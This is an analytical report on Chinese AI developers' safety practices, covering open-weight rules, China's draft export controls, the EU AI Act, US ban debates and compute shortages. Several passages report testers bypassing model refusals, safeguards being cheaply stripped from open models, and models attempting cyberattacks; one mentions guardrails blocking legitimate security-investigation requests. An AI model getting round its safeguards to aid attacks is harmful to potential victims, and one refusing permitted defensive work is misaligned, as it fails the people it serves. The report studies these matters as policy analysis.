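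At a roundtable held in May by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, the legal scholar Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed regulating open-source technology in three tiers. Developers would file basic technology with regulators. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology affecting national security would stay closed, with limited exceptions under strict control.

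Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models whose weights developers may not release. It would include any model that someone could use to work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or that could help find flaws in computer systems. Taken literally, the second criterion would block the open release of almost every good coding model, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, because finding flaws is a normal part of programming. A workable rule would need a threshold for how much help is too much, and applying it would take dangerous-capability evaluations, which filing doesn't require.

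Some people in the industry think publishing model weights adds little danger at present. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to run the largest models at a scale that would threaten China's national security. He said the United States has enough, but it already has stronger models. His argument applies better to threats to the Chinese state than to threats to ordinary victims, because a criminal group doesn't need that much computing power to attack one hospital.

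Webster doubts that Beijing would restrict open models to control content. The authorities already monitor the platforms dissidents would need to reach an audience, and developers train some political restrictions into the weights. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason. If he is right, pressure to restrict weights will come from concern about severe risks, the part of *anquan* where developers now have the fewest binding duties.

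### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls in Announcement No. 48. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's export catalogue, 23 of them related to AI and the rest to biomedicine and solar power. It would prohibit exports of 14 and restrict exports of the other 26.

The proposed prohibitions include AI technology for generating or altering malicious code, and the proposed restrictions include AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. The ministries say they are concerned that attackers could use these tools against critical infrastructure. It is less clear how the two entries would apply to a general-purpose model that can do both.

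The draft also sets thresholds for model weights, and a model has to meet only one of them. They include 10²⁶ operations of training compute and 2 trillion parameters. An operation is a single calculation, such as one addition or multiplication.

Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro exceed the size threshold with 2.8 trillion parameters each, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro falls below it with 1.6 trillion.

The compute threshold is much harder to reach, because the largest Chinese models are sparse, which means that they use only some of their parameters for each token. A common estimate of training compute multiplies three numbers: six operations, the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. Suppose a sparse model has 50 billion active parameters and trains on 30 trillion tokens:

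6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is 9% of the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, according to 问舟. By the same estimate, a model like it would need about 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. The formula leaves out most of the compute used in reinforcement learning, where a model generates many answers for each one it learns from, so a company that does a lot of it would reach the threshold sooner.

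Neither number is a good measure of danger. GLM-5.3 became much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through post-training on the same base model, which added no parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3 in the same way. A size threshold treats the two versions of each model alike. It would also miss a smaller model with strong hacking skills, which would be cheaper for criminals to run than a model of 2.8 trillion parameters. However, officials can check numerical thresholds without running difficult tests.

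The draft is also less restrictive than the thresholds suggest. The controls would not cover technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers, according to EconoTimes. The draft offers automatic licences for new open-source releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews. Foreigners could keep using Chinese models through apps and APIs, because the ministries don't count this as exporting the technology.

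A company could therefore sell access to a powerful closed model worldwide without an export licence, but might need one to send the same model to a foreign customer's servers. That would give developers another small reason to keep models closed. But if licences for open releases really are automatic, the main effect would be to give officials advance notice of what companies publish.

Until the new catalogue takes effect, the announcement requires companies to register specified exports in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad by 22 October, according to an account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. They did so within six days, so the process was evidently not a long safety review.

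Announcement No. 48 probably did not cause Moonshot to remove its cyber data. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro eight days after the draft appeared, which is very little time to change two stages of training and compare the results. Moonshot may have expected such rules after the July meeting, although Reuters did not name it among the companies there. It may also have been reacting to UK AISI and CAISI's finding that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

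The draft also didn't stop Moonshot from publishing the weights on 5 November, while the ministries were still taking comments on a size threshold that the model exceeds. The comment period ended on 15 November, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max as a closed model the next day. But Alibaba had already kept its previous flagship, Qwen3-Max, closed, so the timing is weak evidence that the draft influenced the decision. In early December, Alibaba published the weights of a smaller Qwen4 model and MiniMax promised to publish those of M4, so developers were evidently still planning open releases.

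Concordia AI concluded in October that the controls were not the end of open weights. A Straits Times commentary, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), argued that Beijing was showing that it could stop the flow of models if it wished. A company that expects automatic licences to continue can carry on as before, but one that fears they will end has reason to document its tests now, and perhaps to make money from its API while it develops a closed product.

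### Does openness improve security?

Supporters of open weights argue that releasing them helps cybersecurity defenders. Axios reported that when Hugging Face was investigating a security breach involving OpenAI's models, guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests for help, so it used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead. Moonshot similarly argues that with an open model, more organisations could afford to inspect old software that rarely gets a security review.

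Supporters of open weights also argue that bans mostly affect people who obey them. In their view, criminals will get open models anyway, so everyone else should have them for protection. Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies supported this position in an open letter, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Some of these companies have an interest in the outcome. NVIDIA sells the chips that people use to run open models, and Hugging Face distributes the weights.

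Critics can reply that defenders don't need the weights to benefit from a strong model. A developer could give hospitals, software maintainers and security firms less restricted access through its own service. Anthropic did something like this when it limited Mythos to selected organisations. But the developer then has to decide who deserves access, and it may overlook a small hospital in Kenya. Even Hugging Face, a well-known company, ran into refusals.

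The case for openness is stronger when the risk is cyberattacks than when it is biological weapons. If a model finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can fix it and send the update to millions of computers within days. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so giving attackers and defenders the same biological knowledge would favour the attackers.

The current danger depends on what the models can do. In its discussion of Kimi K3, the news site Semafor noted that people can strip open models of their guardrails, but judged that Chinese models did not yet appear capable of much damage. That judgment is less convincing now than it was in July, because GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's exploit test a few weeks later, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was better at exploits than Kimi K3.

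Kimi K3.1 Pro is still hard for amateurs to run because it needs far more memory than a home computer has, although anyone with enough money can rent suitable servers or find a company that hosts the model with few restrictions. Hardware costs also tend to fall, while the weights remain available. A small criminal group may in a few years be able to run a model that only large organisations can run in 2026, so a developer should consider future users as well as present ones.

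CNAS emphasises measurement errors. Without reliable tests of dangerous capabilities, a developer or regulator will misjudge some models, and any open model it wrongly approves will spread around the world. To address this, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes making openness depend on credible evidence that a developer can reduce the risks effectively. Developers would release models in tiers rather than fully open or fully closed.

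A strict version of that standard could block nearly every capable open model, since testers have bypassed the refusals of both V4 Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro almost completely. A looser version would let companies approve their own releases based on favourable tests. Independent testing before publication, which MiniMax has promised for M4, could narrow the gap between the two.

Wrongly withholding a model is easier to correct than wrongly releasing one. A company that withholds a safe model loses customers and publicity for a few weeks or months, but can still publish it later. If it publishes a dangerous model, it can warn people and release a safer version, but the original weights will still work.

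## Foreign customers, foreign law and stock-market listings

A developer that sells abroad has more reasons to build guardrails than one that sells only in China. Its customers can switch to an American model if they distrust a Chinese one, foreign regulators can fine it, and investors may ask about its risks. If these pressures are strong, the developers that earn the most abroad should take the most care over severe risks. Z.ai and MiniMax are the best pair for testing this because they listed in Hong Kong on 8 and 9 January 2026 and now publish accounts.

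### Who earns money abroad

MiniMax is the more international of the two. More than 70% of its 2025 revenue of $79 million came from international markets, according to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) puts the share from outside mainland China at 60.8% for the first half of 2026, down from 71.8% a year earlier. Sales outside mainland China more than tripled, but the share fell because mainland sales grew more than fivefold.

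Z.ai doesn't break down its 2026 revenue by region. In the first half of 2025, customers outside mainland China, nearly all of them in Malaysia and Singapore, provided 11.6% of what it earned from installing models on customers' own servers. Installations for these foreign customers made up about a tenth of Z.ai's total revenue. The installation business has since shrunk to a small part of the company, so the 2025 figure is a poor guide to where Z.ai's customers are now. Dolphin Research, which summarises company results for investors, reported that Z.ai had 242,000 paying developers in 196 countries and regions by March 2026, but not how much each region paid. When Z.ai announced its 2025 results, Stockopedia still described China as its primary market.

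| First half of 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 954 million yuan (about $142 million) | $117 million |
| Share from outside mainland China | Not reported | 60.8% |
| Largest source of revenue | API and open platform, 86.5% | API platform and business services, 63.4% |
| Other revenue | Mostly models on customers' own servers | Consumer apps, 36.6% |
| Loss | 2.07 billion yuan | $358 million |

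DeepSeek and Moonshot are private companies and don't publish accounts. Alibaba reports the revenue of its cloud division, but not how much Qwen earns abroad. Usage is the best substitute for foreign revenue figures, though heavy use of an open model may bring its developer very little money. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) cites a Mozilla report that seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. Slashdot reported that the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi.

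Public evidence suggests that Z.ai has stronger safety practices than MiniMax, the opposite of what one would expect from their revenue alone. Z.ai published an evaluation note with GLM-5.3 and gave a safety reason for delaying the release of the weights. MiniMax's clearest step so far is its promise to have M4 evaluated before releasing the weights. However, outsiders have tested MiniMax's models much less than Z.ai's, so this is mostly a comparison of what the two companies disclose.

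Foreign customers also differ in what they want. A business that runs agents needs them to resist hijacking, while someone who pays to chat with a fictional character may prefer fewer refusals. Consumer apps provided 70% of MiniMax's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 37% a year later. If business customers ask for more testing, MiniMax now has more reason to provide it, even though the foreign share of its revenue has fallen.

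### What the listings added

Hong Kong's stock exchange requires listed companies to report on environmental, social and governance matters. Z.ai's first such report, the *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026), describes its content controls. An ethics committee reviews models before development and before launch. The service automatically checks everything against a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms, 50 times the minimum that the national content standard suggests, and staff review selected material by hand. An internal team attacks the system to find gaps. Z.ai also gives extra weight to mainstream media in its training data, and its rules for labelling data follow "core socialist values".

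Most of this is meant to comply with Chinese content rules, though Z.ai says its filters are meant to prevent cyberattacks. It also sets "red lines" against using its technology for lethal autonomous weapons or surveillance that violates privacy. These red lines restrict what customers may do but don't specify which capabilities would make Z.ai withhold a model. The chapters on ethics and information security don't describe any dangerous-capability evaluation.

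The report gives Z.ai's electricity use for 2025 to the nearest kilowatt-hour, but it doesn't give the rate at which its models refuse harmful requests. The exchange's reporting code has long covered energy and water, and it wasn't written for AI developers. Z.ai also has a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems. The certificate may reassure foreign buyers, but it covers the company's procedures, not the safety of any particular model.

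In August, Z.ai gave investors more detail in the safety section of its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). It said that Chinese security teams attacked the model and ran automated jailbreak tests before the company released the weights. It also said that outside professionals assessed the model's high-risk capabilities, and that only verified security researchers and institutions can use the most sensitive ones. Z.ai did not name the assessors or give their results. The company probably could not keep limiting access after releasing the weights unless it removed those capabilities from the open version.

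In the same announcement, Z.ai advertises GLM's ability to find software flaws. It counted 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 projects, and it is testing a cybersecurity product with business customers. It argues that outside confirmation of these vulnerabilities helps companies decide whether to use GLM in their systems. Z.ai therefore has a commercial reason to report flaws responsibly and to vet the people who use its strongest tools. It has less commercial reason to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, because no customer is buying that capability.

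MiniMax's business review for the same six months and its outlook discuss performance, cost and growth but not model safety. The two companies listed on the same exchange in the same week, so the listing rules can't explain the difference. Unlisted companies can also disclose useful information. Moonshot, which is private, published a comparison showing that removing cyber data had weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro very little.

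Investors learn more about Chinese regulation than about foreign AI law. Z.ai's non-exhaustive list of principal risks includes China's "increasingly stringent" regulatory environment but no foreign AI law. Z.ai's next large group of shareholders may also be Chinese. According to Caixin Global's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026), Z.ai plans to raise 15 billion yuan ($2.2 billion) in Shanghai, and MiniMax is exploring a listing there too.

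### What the EU's AI Act requires

Of foreign laws, the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring work on severe risks. It covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Selling access through an API and offering the weights for download both count.

Every provider of such a model must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. It must also give information to companies that build on the model and keep technical documentation to give regulators on request. A Chinese developer could meet the requirement to document its model for regulators without publishing anything. Providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Providers of open models are exempt from the documentation duties and don't need a representative.

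The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model does so if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in China's draft export controls. The provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking it), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. These duties apply to both open and closed models.

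Some Chinese flagships probably cross the threshold and others don't. GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained it on about 30 trillion tokens. The usual estimate gives:

6 × (1.8 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the threshold. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 104 billion active parameters, so it would reach 10²⁵ after training on roughly 16 trillion tokens, about half as many as Z.ai used for its much smaller model. Neither estimate includes post-training.

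A developer can also lose the exemption if its licence is too restrictive. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said that a licence isn't open for this purpose if it requires separate permission for some commercial uses or once a product exceeds a certain number of users. Several Chinese developers have moved towards such terms as they try to earn more from their open models.

Another way to deal with the Act is to stay out of Europe. Tencent did this through its licences, without changing the models. The licences for several Hunyuan models, including Hunyuan-A13B from 2025, exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, a European company that builds such a model into a product anyway can become legally responsible for it as the provider.

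Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them, and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for a company with annual revenue below €500 million, such as Z.ai or MiniMax in 2025. That is roughly a fifth of MiniMax's 2025 revenue. Alibaba could in theory be fined more than €3 billion, and its data centres and customers in Europe make it easier to enforce the rules against. This may help explain why Alibaba gave Qwen4-Max extra training against weapons requests, although it has many other reasons to do so.

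The EU AI Act gives models released before August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, until August 2027 to comply. Newer flagship models have no grace period.

### The European code and DeepSeek's policy

Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out specific steps for meeting the Act's duties. None of the nine developers was on the first list of signatories, which the Commission published in August 2025. Meta had also refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show in some other way that they do.

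DeepSeek's December policy is nevertheless much like the code. The code's safety chapter requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks. These are nearly the same as the four areas in DeepSeek's policy, which also uses the term "systemic risk". The code also requires signatories to involve outside evaluators and to explain why they think a model is safe enough to release, and DeepSeek's policy has similar requirements for its model cards. Even the earlier V4 model card contained several items from the documentation the Act requires.

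This is the best sign so far that European law has influenced a Chinese developer's safety practices. It isn't conclusive, because Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework covers similar risks, and DeepSeek could have taken the vocabulary from Concordia AI, which had just given it a "systemic risk assessment". If European law was the reason, DeepSeek was slow to respond to it. It released V4 without safety results in April 2026, eight months after the Act's duties began and four months before the Commission could enforce them.

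### Demands that have little to do with model safety

Most foreign restrictions on Chinese AI concern data or national security. Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025 after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In February, Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices on security grounds, and South Korea's privacy regulator suspended new downloads because of how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy, and downloads resumed in April.

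The South Korean case shows that a company can satisfy a foreign regulator without making its model safer. DeepSeek had to explain where users' data went but did not have to improve its model's refusals. A month after downloads resumed, it released R1-0528, which did very badly in CAISI's jailbreak test.

| Foreign demand | What a developer can do | Does it require a safer model? |
|---|---|---|
| Protect users' personal data | Change its privacy policy or where it stores data | No |
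| Keep Chinese AI off government devices | Very little, since the rule depends on the company's origin | No |
| End alleged military ties | Dispute the allegation or drop the work | No |
| Stop copying American models | Stop unauthorised distillation | Not directly |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk | Test the model and add safeguards | Yes |

American officials have made similar arguments. In April 2025 the House committee on China called DeepSeek a "profound threat" because it collected Americans' data and sent it to China. The committee also proposed barring federal agencies and contractors from buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’*.

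Z.ai has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, so American companies need a government licence to supply it with goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai because of its alleged work with China's military, according to eWeek's *Zhipu Leads China’s ‘AI Tigers’ With Hong Kong IPO*. Making its models better at refusing harmful requests would not address that allegation.

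### The American debate on a ban

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off an argument in Silicon Valley over whether to ban Chinese open models (Feng, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, 2026). Officials were considering milder measures, such as procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews summary of Axios reporting, adds that the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025.

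By mid-October the US government had not blacklisted any of them over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Congress was meanwhile working on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (*Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, The Star, 2026). In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely.

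On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on China published the fullest case against Chinese models, based on a seven-month inquiry. They compared the models to network equipment from Huawei, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later paid billions of dollars to remove. A model could be harder to remove, because a company can modify it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The inquiry looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

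The committees did raise severe risks, including GLM-5.3's ability to build cyber exploits. They said anyone could strip the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also cited attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. But the five headings of their recommendations cover what Americans and their allies should do: build an alternative, find out which models companies are running, share information about threats, punish illicit copying and set lasting rules. None offers Chinese developers better treatment if they strengthen their safeguards.

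If users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards, a promise to add more does little to reassure a foreign government. A developer could still test its models or withhold dangerous ones. An American rule could in principle reward that by admitting models that pass an independent evaluation, but a rule based on nationality does not.

Complaints about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, involve both commercial and safety concerns. OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek had used ChatGPT's answers to create a copy without safety guardrails, and Google and Anthropic have published similar accusations of copying, according to The Edge Singapore. The claim about guardrails is plausible, because a company that copies mostly useful answers will copy few refusals. But the companies making these accusations also lose customers to cheaper Chinese models.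 The Edge Singapore also reported a call for the Commerce Department to consider adding DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to the Entity List.

Moonshot may be the only developer that became more cautious because of the debate. Within three months of Kimi K3 alarming Washington, it removed the cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. American businesses already use Moonshot's model, so the company has good reason to avoid becoming the example that justifies a ban. But the critical test results from UK AISI and CAISI may have mattered as much, and Moonshot has not said that American politics influenced its decision.

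### Who pays for the guardrails

Suppose an American delivery company downloads Kimi and runs it on its own servers to answer customers. Moonshot may earn nothing. If the model gives a customer dangerous advice, the customer will complain to the delivery company, which also has to choose the filters and decide what the model can access. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model. Securing that system is a sensible way to protect the delivery company's customers, but it leaves Moonshot with little financial reason to spend more on making the weights safer.

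The buyers are also unlikely to ask for safety testing. The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies choose Chinese models for their cost, their performance and the freedom to customise them. A business that wants a cheaper customer-service bot, for example, has no reason to ask whether the model was tested for biological risks.

Developers have a stronger incentive to protect people who pay them directly. Z.ai now gets 86.5% of its revenue through its API and open platform, up from 15.2% a year earlier, so a security failure there would threaten most of its business. This gives Z.ai more reason to protect its hosted service than the weights people download.

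New business models could narrow that gap. Some licences for Chinese models now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, which gives those customers a chance to ask for test results. In March 2026, Z.ai began exploring another arrangement, in which foreign hosting companies would offer its closed models on their own servers and share the revenue from each call with Z.ai. The hosts could demand safeguards before agreeing to carry the models.

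Z.ai did more visible safety work after the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List than before. The list limits what American companies may supply to Z.ai, but it doesn't stop foreign developers from paying for GLM. Z.ai told investors that it did not rely on American items covered by the export rules and expected no material harm to its business. It could still lose foreign customers if its service proved unsafe, as well as Chinese customers, who were still its main source of income in 2025.

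## Limited computing power, money and time

Some people in the Chinese AI industry blame American export rules for weak safety work. At the World AI Conference in July 2026, several of them told Asia Society's Alvin Wang Graylin that chip controls leave developers with fewer resources for testing, and that a company short of resources is more likely to cut corners. They argued that the United States would let China have more computing power if it really cared about safety. Z.ai, however, told investors that the export rules would do it no material harm.

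The speakers were anonymous and had an obvious interest in getting more chips. Graylin found that his Chinese contacts most often asked for Washington to remove companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. The speakers' argument could still be right, but only if developers are short of chips and safety testing uses a lot of them.

### Who has the chips

Chinese developers are short of computing power. Practitioners at the conference put Huawei's AI chips, the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's, roughly two generations behind the best international ones. Chinese developers therefore still train their top models largely through partners abroad, on hardware comparable to Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Cottier's *What Huawei’s Horinger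 data center reveals about China’s compute gap*.

Huawei's software adds to the work of using its chips, and engineers who spend weeks adapting a model to them have less time for safety. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) described the software as unstable and poorly documented. It reported that ByteDance and Tencent planned to run finished models on Huawei chips and save their Nvidia chips for training.

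Many restricted chips reach China anyway. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the total at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of Nvidia chips. Part of its evidence is that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. Much of the gap could be innocent, because China records imports by where a server was made, while Taiwan records exports by where it was first sent. But servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000–450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers.

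Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reports that a model's published weights keep traces of the random numbers it started from, which depend on the hardware that generated them. Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group match Blackwell chips, while the same companies' earlier models match an older Nvidia generation. This shows which chips created the initial weights, and the same kind of chip probably did the training.

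Moonshot faces the most specific allegations. According to a July report, the US government says Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*). In November, Bloomberg described documents in which Moonshot agreed to rent 32 servers in China containing banned Nvidia chips. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

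### Who has the money

Brookings points out that Chinese start-ups lack capital as well as chips. Even large Chinese companies spend much less than their American competitors. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group forecasts that Chinese capital spending on AI will reach 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in 2026, and estimates that China's build-out is 15–20% of the American level.

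The companies' AI labs earn less than 8% of what the companies are spending, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium study, expects financing to matter more than chips in the long run. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying "We simply can't afford to train the largest models". If Wright is correct, much of the shortage would remain even if the chip controls were lifted.

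| Developer | Chips | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Mainly Nvidia (2025) | $53 billion plan; negative cash flow |
| ByteDance | Nvidia for training, Huawei for running models (2025 plan) | Large internet business |
| Tencent | Same plan as ByteDance (2025) | Large internet business; negative cash flow |
| Baidu | Mainly Nvidia (2025) | Search business; negative cash flow |
| DeepSeek | Traces of Blackwell | Partly state-owned; can't afford the largest models |
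| Moonshot | Traces of Blackwell; alleged purchases and rentals | — |
| Z.ai | On the US Entity List; trained a version of GLM-5.2 on Huawei chips | Lost 2.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2026 |
| MiniMax | Traces of Blackwell | Lost $358 million in the first half of 2026 |
| StepFun | — | — |

A dash means the question is unresolved. The entries marked 2025 may be out of date because the American rules and Huawei's chips have both changed since then.

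### The American rule on remote access

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could often rent chips abroad that they could not import. The US Commerce Department's export-control office (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to prevent this, and the rule took effect on 19 November.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one data centre. Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

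An earlier American chip rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) in January, uses 21,000 units as a dividing line for a single chip. At that speed, the new threshold is equal to about 570 chips:

12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571

Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The exemption helps ByteDance and Alibaba with their older businesses but not with training chatbots.

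The rule is already affecting suppliers. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks have paused loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that customers or suppliers have delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business. But data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule may limit what developers can do in 2027, but it can't explain why they published so little about safety before it existed.

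### How much computing power a test needs

Suppose a developer puts a model through 10,000 test episodes, and the model processes 100,000 tokens in each. That makes 10⁹ tokens. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about two operations per active parameter for each token, or 10¹¹ operations. The whole set of tests therefore needs:

10⁹ × 10¹¹ = 10²⁰ operations

Training a model of this size on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the tests would use roughly 0.001% as much computing power as the training.

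The estimate assumes that the model processes each token only once, but an agent that rereads its whole history at every step would need more computation. The estimate also leaves out the computation needed to relate each token to earlier ones in a long text, to repeat attempts at a jailbreak, and to run any second model that grades the answers. Even if these factors made the tests use 100 times as much computation, they would still use only about 0.1% as much as the training.

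The same amount of computation also looks small in chip time. Blablová and Rahman list Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, at 989 trillion operations per second. At a tenth of that speed, one H100 would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁰ operations, and 570 would take about half an hour. A Chinese developer could still rent 570 H100s under the new American threshold.

A shortage of chips is therefore a poor excuse for running no dangerous-capability evaluations at all.

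### What the estimate leaves out

Safety work also includes changing the model, which takes far more computing power than testing it. To find out what removing cyber data did to Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot needed a second version of the model trained with the data left in. If a comparison like this repeated stages that account for 5% of a training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, it would take 4.5 × 10²³, or 4,500 times as many as the tests. A company with few spare chips might reasonably do one such experiment instead of five, and end up with weaker safeguards.

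Filters use a lot of computing power because they run continuously. The largest of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard models has 8 billion parameters, so checking each token once takes about 16% as much computation as producing it with a model that has 50 billion active parameters. The total grows with the number of users. ByteDance's Doubao has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). If each of them exchanged 10,000 tokens a month with the chatbot, checking every token once with a filter of that size would take about 5.5 × 10²² operations a month, or 550 times as many as the tests.

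A company can reduce the computing power its filters need by using a smaller filter, or by checking only suspicious conversations, as DeepSeek did with its keyword list for R1. Both choices may let more harmful answers through. Chip shortages could therefore weaken a developer's filters even if they barely affect its safety tests. Chinese developers have to filter their public chatbots for political content, so an optional filter for biology or cyberattacks would be easier to drop.

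Some of the best evidence about severe risks comes from virologists, who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon, and from human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps participants with a dangerous task. Both take money and time but need few chips. Having more chips evidently doesn't lead a company to run uplift trials, since the six Western companies in the Future of Life Institute's index hadn't run any on their flagship models either.

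The delay caused by safety testing may burden developers more than the computing power or money it requires. In mid-2026 Moonshot overtook Z.ai on cyberattack tests within about a month. If a lead lasts four weeks, a three-week evaluation before release uses up most of it.

Launches now seem to be slowing down. According to reports in November 2026, Z.ai's next flagship was behind schedule and Moonshot expected longer gaps between its releases. Longer gaps could help safety by giving testers more time with each model. However, a company delayed by a lack of chips may keep training until the last possible day and then be unwilling to wait for test results. Z.ai published an evaluation note with GLM-5.3. If its next flagship arrives late and without one, the argument about scarce resources will look stronger.

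### Do richer developers do more?

The start-ups have published safety results for a larger share of their releases than Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have, although the way SemiAnalysis counted releases may exaggerate the difference. If computing power determined how much developers test and disclose, these three companies would disclose more, because they have more of it. They may still test more in private, but outsiders can't check.

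Alibaba fits the prediction best because it has safeguards for Qwen4-Max and has released guard models publicly. Tencent and ByteDance also have large businesses that could pay for such work, but neither has described anything similar.

The theory fits the start-ups less well. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax all seem to have had Blackwell chips, yet only Moonshot published a comparison of its model with and without dangerous data. Z.ai is on the Entity List, loses money and has put effort into adapting a model to Huawei's chips. By this theory it should be among the least careful developers, but it gave a safety reason for delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights and did better than DeepSeek in CAISI's tests of biology refusals and resistance to hijacking.

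American companies don't fit this explanation well either. Elon Musk's SpaceX owns Colossus 2, the giant data centre that Cottier compared with Huawei's, but Musk's AI company, xAI, scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba on the Future of Life Institute's index.

A shortage of computing power, money and time may still limit safety work at all nine Chinese developers. A company that could afford ten more safety researchers and a spare cluster of chips might well do more. But that would explain why the general level of safety work is low, not why the companies differ.

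### Do chip controls make Chinese models safer?

Chip controls can reduce danger even if they also reduce safety work, because a less capable model gives criminals less help. Anthropic wants tighter controls on computing power for Chinese labs and argues that a large American lead would also help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has as much of a stake in the outcome as the people Graylin met in Shanghai.

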